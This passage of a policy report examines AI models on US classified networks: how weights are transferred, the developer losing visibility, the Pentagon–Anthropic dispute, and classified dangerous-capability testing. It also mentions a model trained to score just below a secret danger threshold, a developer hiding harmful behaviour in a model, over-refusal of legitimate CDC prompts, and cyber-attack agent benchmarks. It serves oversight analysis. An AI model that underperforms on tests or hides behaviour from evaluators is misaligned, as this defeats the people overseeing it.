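Amazon's expansion does not depend directly on that vote, because the company is investing its own money. It announced the plan in November 2025 and said construction would begin in 2026. At two kilowatts per chip, nearly 1.3 gigawatts could support about 650,000 current AI chips. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said the investment "removes the technology barriers that have held government back".

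Amazon's $50 billion figure is an upper limit, and the company has given no public completion date. It will spread the new capacity across its Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions, but has not said how much each will get. GovCloud holds only unclassified data. Some of the new machines will use Amazon's own Trainium chips, which may not help an agency whose preferred model was built for Nvidia's.

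Amazon also expects the government to pay for what it uses. Some of the $9 billion could go toward renting capacity in these buildings, so adding it to Amazon's $50 billion would probably count some chips twice. If Congress provides less than the agencies want, Amazon has a reason to build the classified part more slowly.

By December 2026, the clearest result was Secret Cloud for Industry, which opened classified computing to more customers but did not necessarily add any current chips. AWS still described the 1.3 gigawatts as a goal when it launched the service. No public source appears to confirm that Grace Blackwell systems from the expansion are running in a Top Secret region, or that the $800 million has paid for any.

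Large data centers commonly take two years or more to build, and classified ones then need accreditation and authorization. If construction began on schedule, much of the new capacity would probably not be ready until 2028, though some could come sooner if Amazon already has suitable buildings. Nvidia typically releases a new chip every year, so a site designed only for Grace Blackwell could be out of date when it opens. Agencies would do better to pay for buildings with spare power and cooling and to choose the chips as late as possible.

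## Commercial models running on classified networks

US agencies have run commercial AI models on classified networks since 2024, despite the shortage of current chips. By September 2026, the Pentagon said it had replaced most of one developer's models with rivals' models. Agencies can therefore bring finished models into government systems for inference, and the engineering is not especially difficult. The main drawbacks are that classified users often get a model months after the public, and its developer may no longer be able to see how it performs.

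### From the developer's servers to an analyst's screen

Suppose an agency wants the trillion-weight model from the earlier examples, which fills about a terabyte. Staff copy the weights onto an approved disk or send them through a guard. At one gigabit a second, the transfer would take a little over two hours. Staff can compare checksums, short codes calculated from the files on each side of the gap, to confirm that nothing changed on the way, but matching checksums do not rule out tampering before the files left the developer.

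Security scanners are designed to find malicious programs and reveal very little about a model's weights, which can number a trillion. Some older file formats for weights can also contain executable code, so a careful agency would accept only formats that cannot.

The weights need serving software to run. This software spreads them across the chips, queues users' questions and returns the answers. Engineers installing it on an ordinary server download dozens of supporting packages from the internet. For a classified network, they have to collect and scan these packages in advance and make sure that none needs internet access to check a license. They may also have to adapt the software to chips older than the developer's.

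The fullest public account of testing is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Defense Department. Cloud providers and the department both test each new Claude model before anyone uses it in operations. Testers give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its behavior with a baseline and with people's responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, though it responds to the department's feedback.

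A newly installed model has no access to the agency's own reports. Engineers usually connect it to a search system, which finds relevant documents and adds passages from them to the user's question. This leaves the model's weights unchanged. The search system must limit results to documents that match each user's clearance and need to know. Otherwise an analyst could ask a routine question and get an answer drawn from a compartment she hasn't been briefed into. If the model can also use tools, for example to query a database or send a message, each tool needs its own permissions.

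The agency has to repeat much of this work for every new version. According to the court order, developers cannot patch Claude like ordinary software, so each new model completely replaces the old one. Anthropic can supply an update only if the government and its cloud provider approve it, according to *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026), an article based on WIRED's reporting. The agency also has to check that instructions written for the old model still work with the new one. A cautious operator would run both versions side by side for a while, which requires spare chips.

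### Models in use, and models only under agreement

Bloomberg reported on May 7, 2024, that Microsoft had deployed OpenAI's GPT-4 with no internet connection, for intelligence agencies to use on top-secret information (Manson, 2024). A Microsoft executive said no major language model had run in full isolation before. The model could read the agencies' files but could not learn from them.

According to McKay's *Microsoft Deploys Secure, Air-Gapped GPT-4 AI Model for US Intelligence Agencies*, the project took 18 months and included overhauling an existing AI supercomputer in Iowa. It must therefore have begun around November 2022, about four months before OpenAI released GPT-4. Microsoft probably spent much of that time building an isolated environment that it could reuse for the next model.

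Intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude since Anthropic's 2024 deal with Palantir and Amazon, whose software and cloud services the agencies already had. Since March 2025, the Defense Department has used Claude Gov, a set of models made for national security customers, through partners' platforms. When Anthropic publicly announced the models that June in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, agencies were already using them in classified environments.

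Anthropic also obtained a Top Secret company clearance, but the vetting took 18 months. A developer that starts without a clearance may have to add much of that time to the one to three years a SCIF can take. Working through a cleared partner avoids some of the wait because the partner already has the contracts, staff and approved systems.

The third case is at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which designs nuclear weapons. The laboratory opened its Venado supercomputer in April 2024 and used it for open science for about a year. It had always planned to move the machine to a secure network afterwards, according to the laboratory's *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025). Before the move, the laboratory and OpenAI agreed to install OpenAI's o-series models, which reason at length before answering. By August 28, 2025, Venado was running o3 on the classified network,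 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced. Researchers at the other nuclear weapons laboratories can use it too.

Venado is an exception to the rule that a public data center is hard to convert to classified use, because the laboratory already controlled a guarded site, had no commercial customers to move out, and had planned the change from the beginning. The machine uses Nvidia's Grace Hopper superchips, which are one generation older than the Grace Blackwell chips that agencies were short of in 2026.

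In its March 2026 complaint against the Pentagon, Anthropic said Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on the Defense Department's classified systems. That claim need not contradict the other two cases, because Microsoft built its service for intelligence agencies and Los Alamos belongs to the Energy Department.

The Pentagon then expanded its pool of suppliers, announcing agreements on May 1, 2026 with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and the Nvidia-backed startup Reflection. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* says all eight "will provide resources to deploy their capabilities" at IL6 and IL7.

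The announcement was a promise about the future and gave no dates or payments. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were already on contract and others were still settling the details. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* reported that it was unclear whether all eight had full authorization yet, and the Pentagon did not answer the outlet's questions.

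By September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, had said that people using Maven had tried newer versions of ChatGPT as well as Grok, the model from SpaceX's AI business. Maven is Palantir's system for analyzing intelligence and planning operations.

| Models | Agreement or plan | Best public evidence of classified use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in Microsoft's isolated cloud | Project began around November 2022 | Microsoft called it deployed in May 2024 |
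| Claude, through Palantir and Amazon | 2024 deal | Court record of Claude Gov in use since March 2025 |
| OpenAI's o3 on Venado | Agreed before the machine moved in 2025 | Laboratory announcement in August 2025 |
| ChatGPT and Grok on Maven | Included in the May 2026 agreements | Michael's account in September 2026 |
| Models from Google, Nvidia and Reflection | Included in the May 2026 agreements | Little evidence of use under the agreements |

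Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are missing from the last two rows because they probably contribute mainly the clouds that run other companies' models. An agreement with eight companies therefore does not give classified users a choice of eight leading models.

### What the developer can no longer see

A developer can monitor its public service for misuse, block dangerous requests and fix faults as they appear. It loses most of these abilities when its model moves to a classified network.

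According to the court order, Anthropic only supplies the model in these deployments. It cannot see the Defense Department's prompts, and it cannot change or shut down the model. The weights also stay fixed after installation, so the model does not change as people use it.

This evidence is unusually strong, even though it comes from Anthropic's own head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy. The Pentagon first justified its action against the company by warning that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. That gave the Pentagon a strong incentive to produce evidence of remote access, but it did not, and it later dropped the argument.

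For a model such as Claude in a provider's classified cloud, access probably divides as follows:

| | Prompts and answers | Deployed weights | Power over the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts | Their own | No access | None |
| The agency | Yes, if it keeps logs | Controls who can reach them | Can approve, refuse or remove a version |
| The cloud provider's cleared operators | Depends on the contract and encryption | Run the servers that hold them | Can install a version with government approval |
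| The developer | None | No access, though it keeps its own copy | Can only offer a replacement |

Anthropic protects its commercial models with trained behavior, live monitoring and a usage policy. On a classified network, the trained behavior remains because it is part of the model's weights, but most of the live monitoring is lost. Claude Gov has a limited monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. The usage policy still applies as a contract, although Anthropic has no technical way to enforce it.

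A developer may therefore learn about a problem only if somebody reports it. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that a commercial version of Claude was refusing some legitimate prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix this. That system was unclassified, but a user on a classified system might be unable to show Anthropic the prompt that failed.

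The same problem affects the rules on use. According to Michael, an Anthropic executive once asked a military software supplier about Claude's use in an operation. Anthropic later told the Pentagon that it had no objection. Michael also said that Anthropic had proposed that officials call it in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. Without a call, the company could not have known what they were doing.

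Other developers may have different arrangements. OpenAI reportedly agreed with the Pentagon on a "safety layer". Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, dismissed it in a staff memo as "safety theater". It is unclear what the layer does or whether OpenAI can see anything it records.

Without live monitoring, much depends on what a model will refuse to do. Contract papers that Biddle (2026) obtained for *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* include a clause with the Pentagon's request for a version of OpenAI's model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected the clause and that the signed contract omits it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the final version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Even if the document was only a draft, it shows what the Pentagon wanted. Some of the refusals the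 Pentagon wanted to avoid would have been mistakes like those the CDC encountered, but others might have been the last technical check on misuse.

The weights are also harder to protect because the developer does not control the copy on the classified network. Such a network is probably safer than most offices, but CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* points out that air-gapped weapons networks are not immune to attack, and that the unclassified research systems around them are less restricted. An attacker could steal the model from those research systems while staff prepare it for transfer, or from the developer itself.

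### How long the Pentagon took to replace Claude

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic in 2026 is the best evidence of how quickly an agency can change suppliers. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes and said no company should have a veto over military decisions. Anthropic would not drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible.

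On February 27, President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk. A March 5 memo gave the military 180 days, until September 1, to remove the products. A federal judge suspended these measures three weeks later but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers.

On September 10, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the work had moved to other models, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. He said that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. No one appears to have publicly confirmed since then that the move is complete.

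The 90 percent figure is rough. Michael did not say whether he was counting systems, users or contracts, and he had led the negotiations with Anthropic, so he had a reason to make the change sound easy. But his account is plausible for Maven. Palantir runs the platform and can connect a different model without changing the user interface, while an agency with many small custom systems has to adjust and test each one.

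If "months ago" means at least two months, Maven changed models within about four and a half months of the February order. The remaining systems took more than six months. That includes the time to get rival models approved and installed, since Claude had reportedly been the only frontier model on the department's classified systems. The switch could have been much faster if a second model had already been running. Michael called relying on one model a mistake.

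The Pentagon made this move a priority and its new suppliers were eager for the work, so an ordinary agency might take longer. Even so, the case supports the argument that agencies can change suppliers more easily when models run on the government's own networks.

The legal fight continues because the Pentagon designated Anthropic under two separate laws. On August 27 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on most of its claims. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on September 25, and on October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on November 20 that the full court would probably agree.

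After dropping the claim about remote access, the Pentagon said that Anthropic might hide harmful behavior in a future model, a concern that applies to every developer. The California judge replied that many defense technology suppliers could do something similar with their updates. Neither side disputed that the military tests each new model before using it, but testers cannot try every prompt. Agencies that depend on commercial models therefore have to trust the developer to some extent, or run models from several developers and compare their answers.

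### How far behind the public classified users are

The delay before a model reaches classified users is hard to measure, because agencies seldom announce which version they have. Two cases have clear dates:

| Model | Public release | Announced on a classified network | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 14, 2023 | May 7, 2024 | 420 days |
| o3 | April 16, 2025 | August 28, 2025 | 134 days |

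The second delay was less than a third of the first, but two cases are too few to establish a trend. Microsoft was also building a new kind of service, while Los Alamos was adding a model to a machine it already had. Both figures could be too high, because classified use may have begun before it was announced.

Both delays are long by the standards of AI. OpenAI released GPT-5 three weeks before Los Alamos announced that it was running o3. It released GPT-4o, a faster successor to GPT-4, six days after the news of Microsoft's isolated service. Even the shorter delay is longer than the 90-day lead that, by some estimates, American models have over Chinese ones.

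Claude Gov does not fit this comparison because Anthropic made it for government customers and never released it to the public. The NSA's use of Mythos suggests that the delay can disappear. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 without releasing it publicly, and news reports around that time said the NSA was already deploying it. At least some of that use was probably on classified networks, since officials described an advanced Anthropic model as a way around the chip shortage on those networks.

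For comparison, GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for everyday work, is approved for sensitive unclassified data up to Impact Level 5. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and officials said that ChatGPT, Grok and Claude would soon follow. In June, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to arrive in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). ChatGPT and Grok appeared on August 31 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*), but the dispute kept Claude off the platform.

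ChatGPT took almost nine months to reach GenAI.mil, an unclassified platform, about twice as long as o3 took to reach the air-gapped Venado. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) mentions months of security testing. That testing may have been more demanding because GenAI.mil is meant for more than three million people, while Venado is meant for researchers at a few laboratories. But the comparison suggests that the air gap causes only a small part of the delay. Agencies could probably save more time by starting their tests before a model's public release than by speeding up the transfer.

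### What users say is still missing

Few people who use these models on classified networks have publicly described their experience. Michael said Maven users liked the newer ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than both. He was defending the decision to drop Claude, and he may have been comparing new versions of ChatGPT with an old version of Claude. Anthropic says its government customers had only praised Claude's performance, and Hegseth told the company in February that the model had "exquisite capabilities".

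Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon policy adviser now at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, welcomed the May agreements. She told DefenseScoop that much Pentagon work consists of filling in forms, formatting talking points and printing briefing papers, and that AI could make this much easier. With several models, users could compare answers and learn that the systems differ. She thought the next step was to train people not to rely too heavily on AI.

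Complaints about the unclassified GenAI.mil are more specific. One official told Vincent that they got as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. The official could not connect GenAI.mil to other software, use it in an email inbox or build agents, which are AI systems that carry out a series of steps on their own. Another official was more positive and refused to look at any work that staff had not run through AI at least once.

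The complaint about agents is puzzling, because the War Department said in May that GenAI.mil users had deployed hundreds of thousands of them. The official may not have had access to that feature, or may have meant something more capable than the platform's simple assistants. The department also reported 1.3 million users and tens of millions of prompts in five months. Those totals work out to between 15 and 75 prompts per person, which suggests that most people used the platform only occasionally.

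Classified users could well have the same problems, though these accounts do not establish that they do. A model that can only chat is much easier to approve than one that can open files, search several databases and send messages, because each connection could expose information to someone without a need to know. An agency could therefore install the same model the public uses and still be able to do much less with it.

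## Testing models for dangerous capabilities at classified levels

Before a developer releases a model, officials may want to know whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into a military network. Much of that testing can use public material, but some requires classified information. In August 2026 the NSA was experimenting with Anthropic's Mythos, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026), which cites the New York Times. The agency was testing the defenses of US military networks and measuring how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. Anyone who read those tests would learn something about how well the NSA knows those countries' networks.

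Testing models for dangerous capabilities at classified levels is difficult mainly because it requires both a company's model and the government's secrets, and each side has good reasons not to share what it has.

### What can be secret in a test

Officials might classify any of five parts of a test:

- The questions may describe a real weapon, network or undisclosed software flaw. Even the choice of topics can show what worries an agency.
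- The correct answers may be more dangerous than the questions. It might be harmless to ask why a certain weapon design fails, while the answer would help a weapons program fix it.
- The pass mark is the score above which officials treat a model as dangerous. A developer that knew it could train a model to score just below it.
- The results show which models are most worth stealing or misusing.
- The tools may include attack software or a working copy of a military network.

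The parts of a test can have different classifications. An agency could use published questions and keep only the pass mark secret. The developer would then know its model's score but not whether the model had passed.

### Three ways to run a classified test

An agency can test a model for dangerous capabilities by moving its weights onto a classified system, by asking it substitute questions that contain no classified information, or by running it outside the classified environment and grading its answers in a secure facility.

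| Arrangement | What could leak | What testers lose | Computing needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the weights into a classified system | The unreleased model, if someone steals the agency's copy | Time, and help from the developer's engineers | At least one classified server with suitable chips |
| Send sanitized questions to the model outside | The agency's interests, from the pattern of questions | Confidence that the score applies to the real problem | Only the developer's own servers |
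| Have cleared experts grade outputs in a SCIF | Secret answers, a little at a time, through the grades | Quick follow-up questions and most tests of agents | An approved computer for reading, plus the developer's servers |

Moving the weights to the agency's classified network gives the most realistic test, because testers can use their real questions and tools without revealing them to the developer. But testers usually want a version without the safeguards that make the public model refuse requests, since a refusal shows little about what the model could do. The agency's copy would therefore be more dangerous in the wrong hands than the public product. Installation also takes time. Los Alamos announced 134 days after o3's public release that the model was running on its secure network. A test meant to inform a release would have to begin before the release, months earlier than Los Alamos's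 announcement. The shortage of current chips could delay installation further.

Officials can test a model on the developer's own servers if they first remove classified details from the questions. For example, they might replace a real military network with an invented one that has the same kind of flaw. They can then test the newest version of the model on the day it is ready, with the developer's engineers there to help it perform at its best. However, the invented network may be easier or harder than the real one. Cleared staff could check this by giving both versions of the task to an older model that already runs on a classified network. If the older model did much better on the invented network, the sanitized test would probably overstate the danger.

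Grading in a SCIF works best for testing what a model knows. The developer asks the model unclassified questions, and staff take the answers into the secure room, which is easier than moving material out. An expert there can recognize a correct step in a weapon design without revealing it to anyone outside. However, this takes a lot of expert time. If each answer took ten minutes to grade, one specialist would need about two working weeks to grade 500.

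The grades also have to stay inside the classified environment or be released only as a summary. Twenty yes-or-no grades can in principle identify one correct answer among a million possibilities, so a developer that received a grade for every answer could gradually work out the secret.

Testing for nuclear weapons capabilities is harder under both arrangements that leave the model outside classified systems, because the Atomic Energy Act can apply to weapons data regardless of who produced it. A model's answer might therefore be classified while it is still on the developer's ordinary servers. The developer and the agency would need to agree in advance on how to handle such an answer.

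A sensible testing program would probably combine the three. Sanitized questions can screen every new model cheaply, and experts can grade the answers that look worrying. Moving the weights makes the most sense for a model that comes close to the danger level, or for a test that needs classified tools.

### The nuclear tests with Anthropic

The best-documented example is the testing by the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for US nuclear weapons. The NNSA began assessing Claude in April 2024, and its staff spent a year red teaming the models (deliberately trying to draw out dangerous answers).

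Anthropic says the red teaming took place in "a secure environment" but does not give the classification level or say whether the model's weights were moved there. Its account also doesn't include any results on how much Claude knew about nuclear weapons. The published figures are for a classifier the two sides built afterwards, a separate AI system that sorts conversations into concerning and harmless ones.

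The NNSA first wrote a list of signs that a conversation might be about developing a nuclear weapon, as opposed to nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that allowed it to be shared with Anthropic's team. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier. It then generated more than 300 test prompts based on examples from the NNSA, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, whose staff checked whether each label was right. The two sides then made changes and repeated the process.

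Inventing the prompts kept the NNSA from seeing real users' conversations and Anthropic from seeing the classified knowledge behind the list.

In preliminary testing, the classifier labeled 96.2 percent of prompts correctly. It caught 94.8 percent of the concerning prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were concerning, so a test of about 300 would have included only about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless conversations would have about a 45 percent chance of flagging none of 80.

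Almost all real conversations are harmless, so even an accurate classifier can flag far more harmless conversations than dangerous ones. Suppose one nuclear conversation in 10,000 is dangerous, and the classifier catches about 95 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. Out of a million conversations, it would catch about 95 dangerous ones and flag almost 10,000 harmless ones.

Anthropic found false alarms after it began using the classifier on a limited share of Claude traffic, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that August. Some flagged users were only discussing news from the Middle East, and a second system that summarizes several flagged conversations together correctly labeled these conversations harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red team, whose members did not know it was running. This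 is encouraging but limited evidence, because those testers wrote deliberately alarming prompts, whereas a real weapons program would try to be discreet.

The project shows that a few cleared specialists can turn classified knowledge into something a developer can use in its ordinary products without needing a SCIF. However, Anthropic cannot tell whether the NNSA omitted an important indicator from the list because it was classified, so the company has to trust the agency's judgment about what was safe to share.

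### CAISI's evaluations, and how many were classified

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, works with more developers and covers more kinds of risk. On May 5, 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which were still in force, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

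The agreements let the government test models before and after release. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released.

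None of those 40 evaluations is known to have been classified. NIST says the agreements "support testing in classified environments", so such tests are possible, but it doesn't say whether any have taken place. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* went further and reported that the models "will be tested in classified environments", but this referred to future tests. Some of the 40 may well have been classified, since officials might keep even the existence of a classified test secret.

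The center has since been renamed, however, and NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives it the job of leading "unclassified evaluations" of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It is also supposed to coordinate with the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies. The most natural division of labor would be for the center to deal with the developers and run the unclassified tests, while those agencies run the classified ones on their own systems.

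CAISI would struggle to do much classified testing alone. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. A single rack of 72 current chips would take more than half of that budget at the cost per megawatt that Amazon expects for its government data centers. The center has also had trouble keeping a leader. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the job after four days in April, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July.

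### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

President Trump made the NSA more central to this work on June 2, 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, 60 days to create two things.

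The first is a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The process measures only hacking and similar skills, so a model that was very good at designing pathogens but poor at attacking computers would not qualify. The nuclear work and any biological testing therefore still depend on separate agreements.

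The second is a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules to protect the model from leaks, theft and misuse. The 30 days come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, not necessarily right before the public release. The government helps choose those partners. The order states that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license or permit for releasing a model.

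The text is unclear about what the NSA director decides. It directs the agencies to build the benchmark, set the threshold and share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". It then gives "such a determination" to the director, in consultation with other officials. Defense One takes the phrase to mean deciding which models meet the threshold. The letter in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) takes it to mean deciding when to share assessments. It could also mean setting the threshold. The NSA has a large role under any of these readings because it is one of the three agencies that develop the benchmark.

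Thirty days is probably enough to run a prepared benchmark, at least on the developer's own servers, but it would not allow anything like the NNSA's year of red teaming. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists possible gaps in the order, including a review that is too short, developers who decline to take part, and a definition that covers too few models. It also notes that collecting sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems could make those systems a target.

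The White House said on August 3 that its AI framework was finished. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, and that officials would not publish the framework or disclose its contents even though it was unclassified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The White House does not appear to have published the framework since.

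The White House told developers in August that the program would exclude open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. This gap in the framework may matter least for classified testing, because an agency can copy a public model onto a classified network without the developer's permission and test it for as long as it likes.

### Why the NSA wants access, and who checks its work

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference on August 27 that the agency wanted access to "all the models". He argued that the newest systems can do far more than the AI the agency has used for decades. He did not name the companies involved or say whether any had shared an unreleased model. Defense One notes that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy inside a government system, or testing it against classified networks. Only the last two would normally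 require moving weights or secrets across a classification boundary.

The practical case for having the NSA test models is that it knows how real attacks work and already has cleared specialists, secure buildings and classified tools. Supporters of the order want the government to get what the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) calls an "early look" at powerful models, so that officials learn about security risks before attackers can use them. The NSA also runs the national code-breaking effort, so it is well placed to recognize an unexpected discovery in cryptography, as the events of December showed.

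Before the order, access depended on separate arrangements with each agency. In April 2026, the NSA and CAISI could use Anthropic's Mythos Preview but CISA could not, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). This left out the agency that helps hospitals and utilities prepare for the attacks such a model might make possible.

It is less clear how voluntary the system is in practice. VandeHei reported in December that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, and compared the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime". He did not name the models or explain the legal basis. If he is right, developers face something close to the approval process that the order rules out, without the usual published rules or appeals.

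Hickok (2026) acknowledges in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that a classified benchmark prevents adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. But Hickok, who leads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives the Government Accountability Office no role. Developers' own staff may not know the threshold unless they have clearances. A company without its own clearance could therefore learn that its model is "covered" and have no way to find out why.

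The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads the order as letting the NSA director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, and objects that no outside expert could then catch a mistake. The agency could choose poor tests and then treat the scores as proof that a model was safe.

The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centers as independent assessors. These are nonprofit organizations that do long-term research for a government sponsor and face limits on outside work, so they would not depend on money from the developers they assessed. It names four candidates:

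- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
- the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing
- MIT Lincoln Laboratory
- Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute

All four already have secure facilities and technical staff, so the government would not have to wait years for new SCIFs. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The federation accepts that an extra assessor would take time and money, which could be a serious problem in a 30-day window.

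The proposal would make the assessors more independent of developers than of the NSA. All four centers work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and the NSA sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses' center. They could still find technical errors, and would be more likely to report them if someone other than the NSA chose the assessor and received its findings. For example, the government could give one center the classified questions and a sample of past results, and ask it whether the threshold separates dangerous models from harmless ones. That check could happen between releases, so it would not use any of a developer's 30 days.

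None of this would give the public much information. The simplest improvement would be to publish the framework, which is not classified, along with the number of models tested each year and the number that crossed the threshold. Those totals would reveal little about the tests.

### What CAISI stopped publishing

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies put the order into effect. The story cited unnamed sources, as Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* pointed out. Senator Budd, a Republican, cited the same story in a letter asking the White House to let CAISI publish its research where possible, but treated it as a report rather than an established fact (Budd, 2026). No official appears to have confirmed the instruction publicly.

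Later accounts were more definite. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June, and the Associated Press wrote in November that the center "has stopped publishing its research".

That is too broad. CAISI's publication list at NIST includes three assessments of Chinese models completed after the reported instruction. They cover Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which CAISI tested jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute. The center has also issued guidance on handling incidents during training and testing, and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people with a task. None of its reports since June is mainly about an American model.

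This evidence better fits a narrower limit, in which CAISI can apparently publish on Chinese models and on methods but does not publish assessments of American models. However, the list also appears to show no report devoted to an American model in the year before June. The last one covered a joint test with the British, conducted when the center was still called the US AI Safety Institute. The instruction may therefore have blocked reports the center was planning, or it may have confirmed CAISI's existing practice.

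CAISI's reports on Chinese models may also have become narrower. In August, Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to the Commerce Department about reporting that CAISI no longer published findings on censorship and propaganda in those models (Khanna 2026). Under Trump's AI plan, CAISI was supposed to research both and publish evaluations as appropriate.

CAISI's independence is also in question. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed an earlier story that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. Closer ties could bring the center more money and influence, but outsiders would find it harder to trust a favorable assessment of an American company's model, particularly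 if the evidence were classified.

### Agent tests inside an air gap

The joint report *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026) also describes in some detail how officials test AI agents. The evaluators gave the model access to a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" and told it to attack. The network has about 20 computers in four sections, and a complete attack takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

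Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps, and one of them finished in six of ten attempts and another in seven. The evaluators caution that the network has no active defenders, that setting off alarms carries no penalty, and that the network contains a route its designers deliberately built in.

This test does not require the internet. The whole network is software, so an agency could copy it and the model onto an air-gapped system. The agency could also make the test more realistic there by adding defenders, classified attack tools or a copy of a real military network. The same is true of the other main test in the report, ExploitBench, in which models try to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser.

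The computing needs are manageable. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, so ten attempts could use a billion. At the chip speed assumed earlier, an eight-chip server would take about three days to process a billion tokens with a trillion-weight model. Generating text uses chips much less efficiently than training does, so one server could actually take weeks. An agency that wanted results within 30 days would need several servers or fewer attempts.

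The test also needs supporting software. An agent that gets stuck will often download a tool or look up documentation. Staff can bring in copies of popular software libraries and reference sites in advance, but they have to guess what the model will need. If they miss something, the model may fail for lack of a file that any attacker could find online in seconds, and officials would underestimate the danger. Running some of the same tasks outside the facility with internet access would show how large this effect is.

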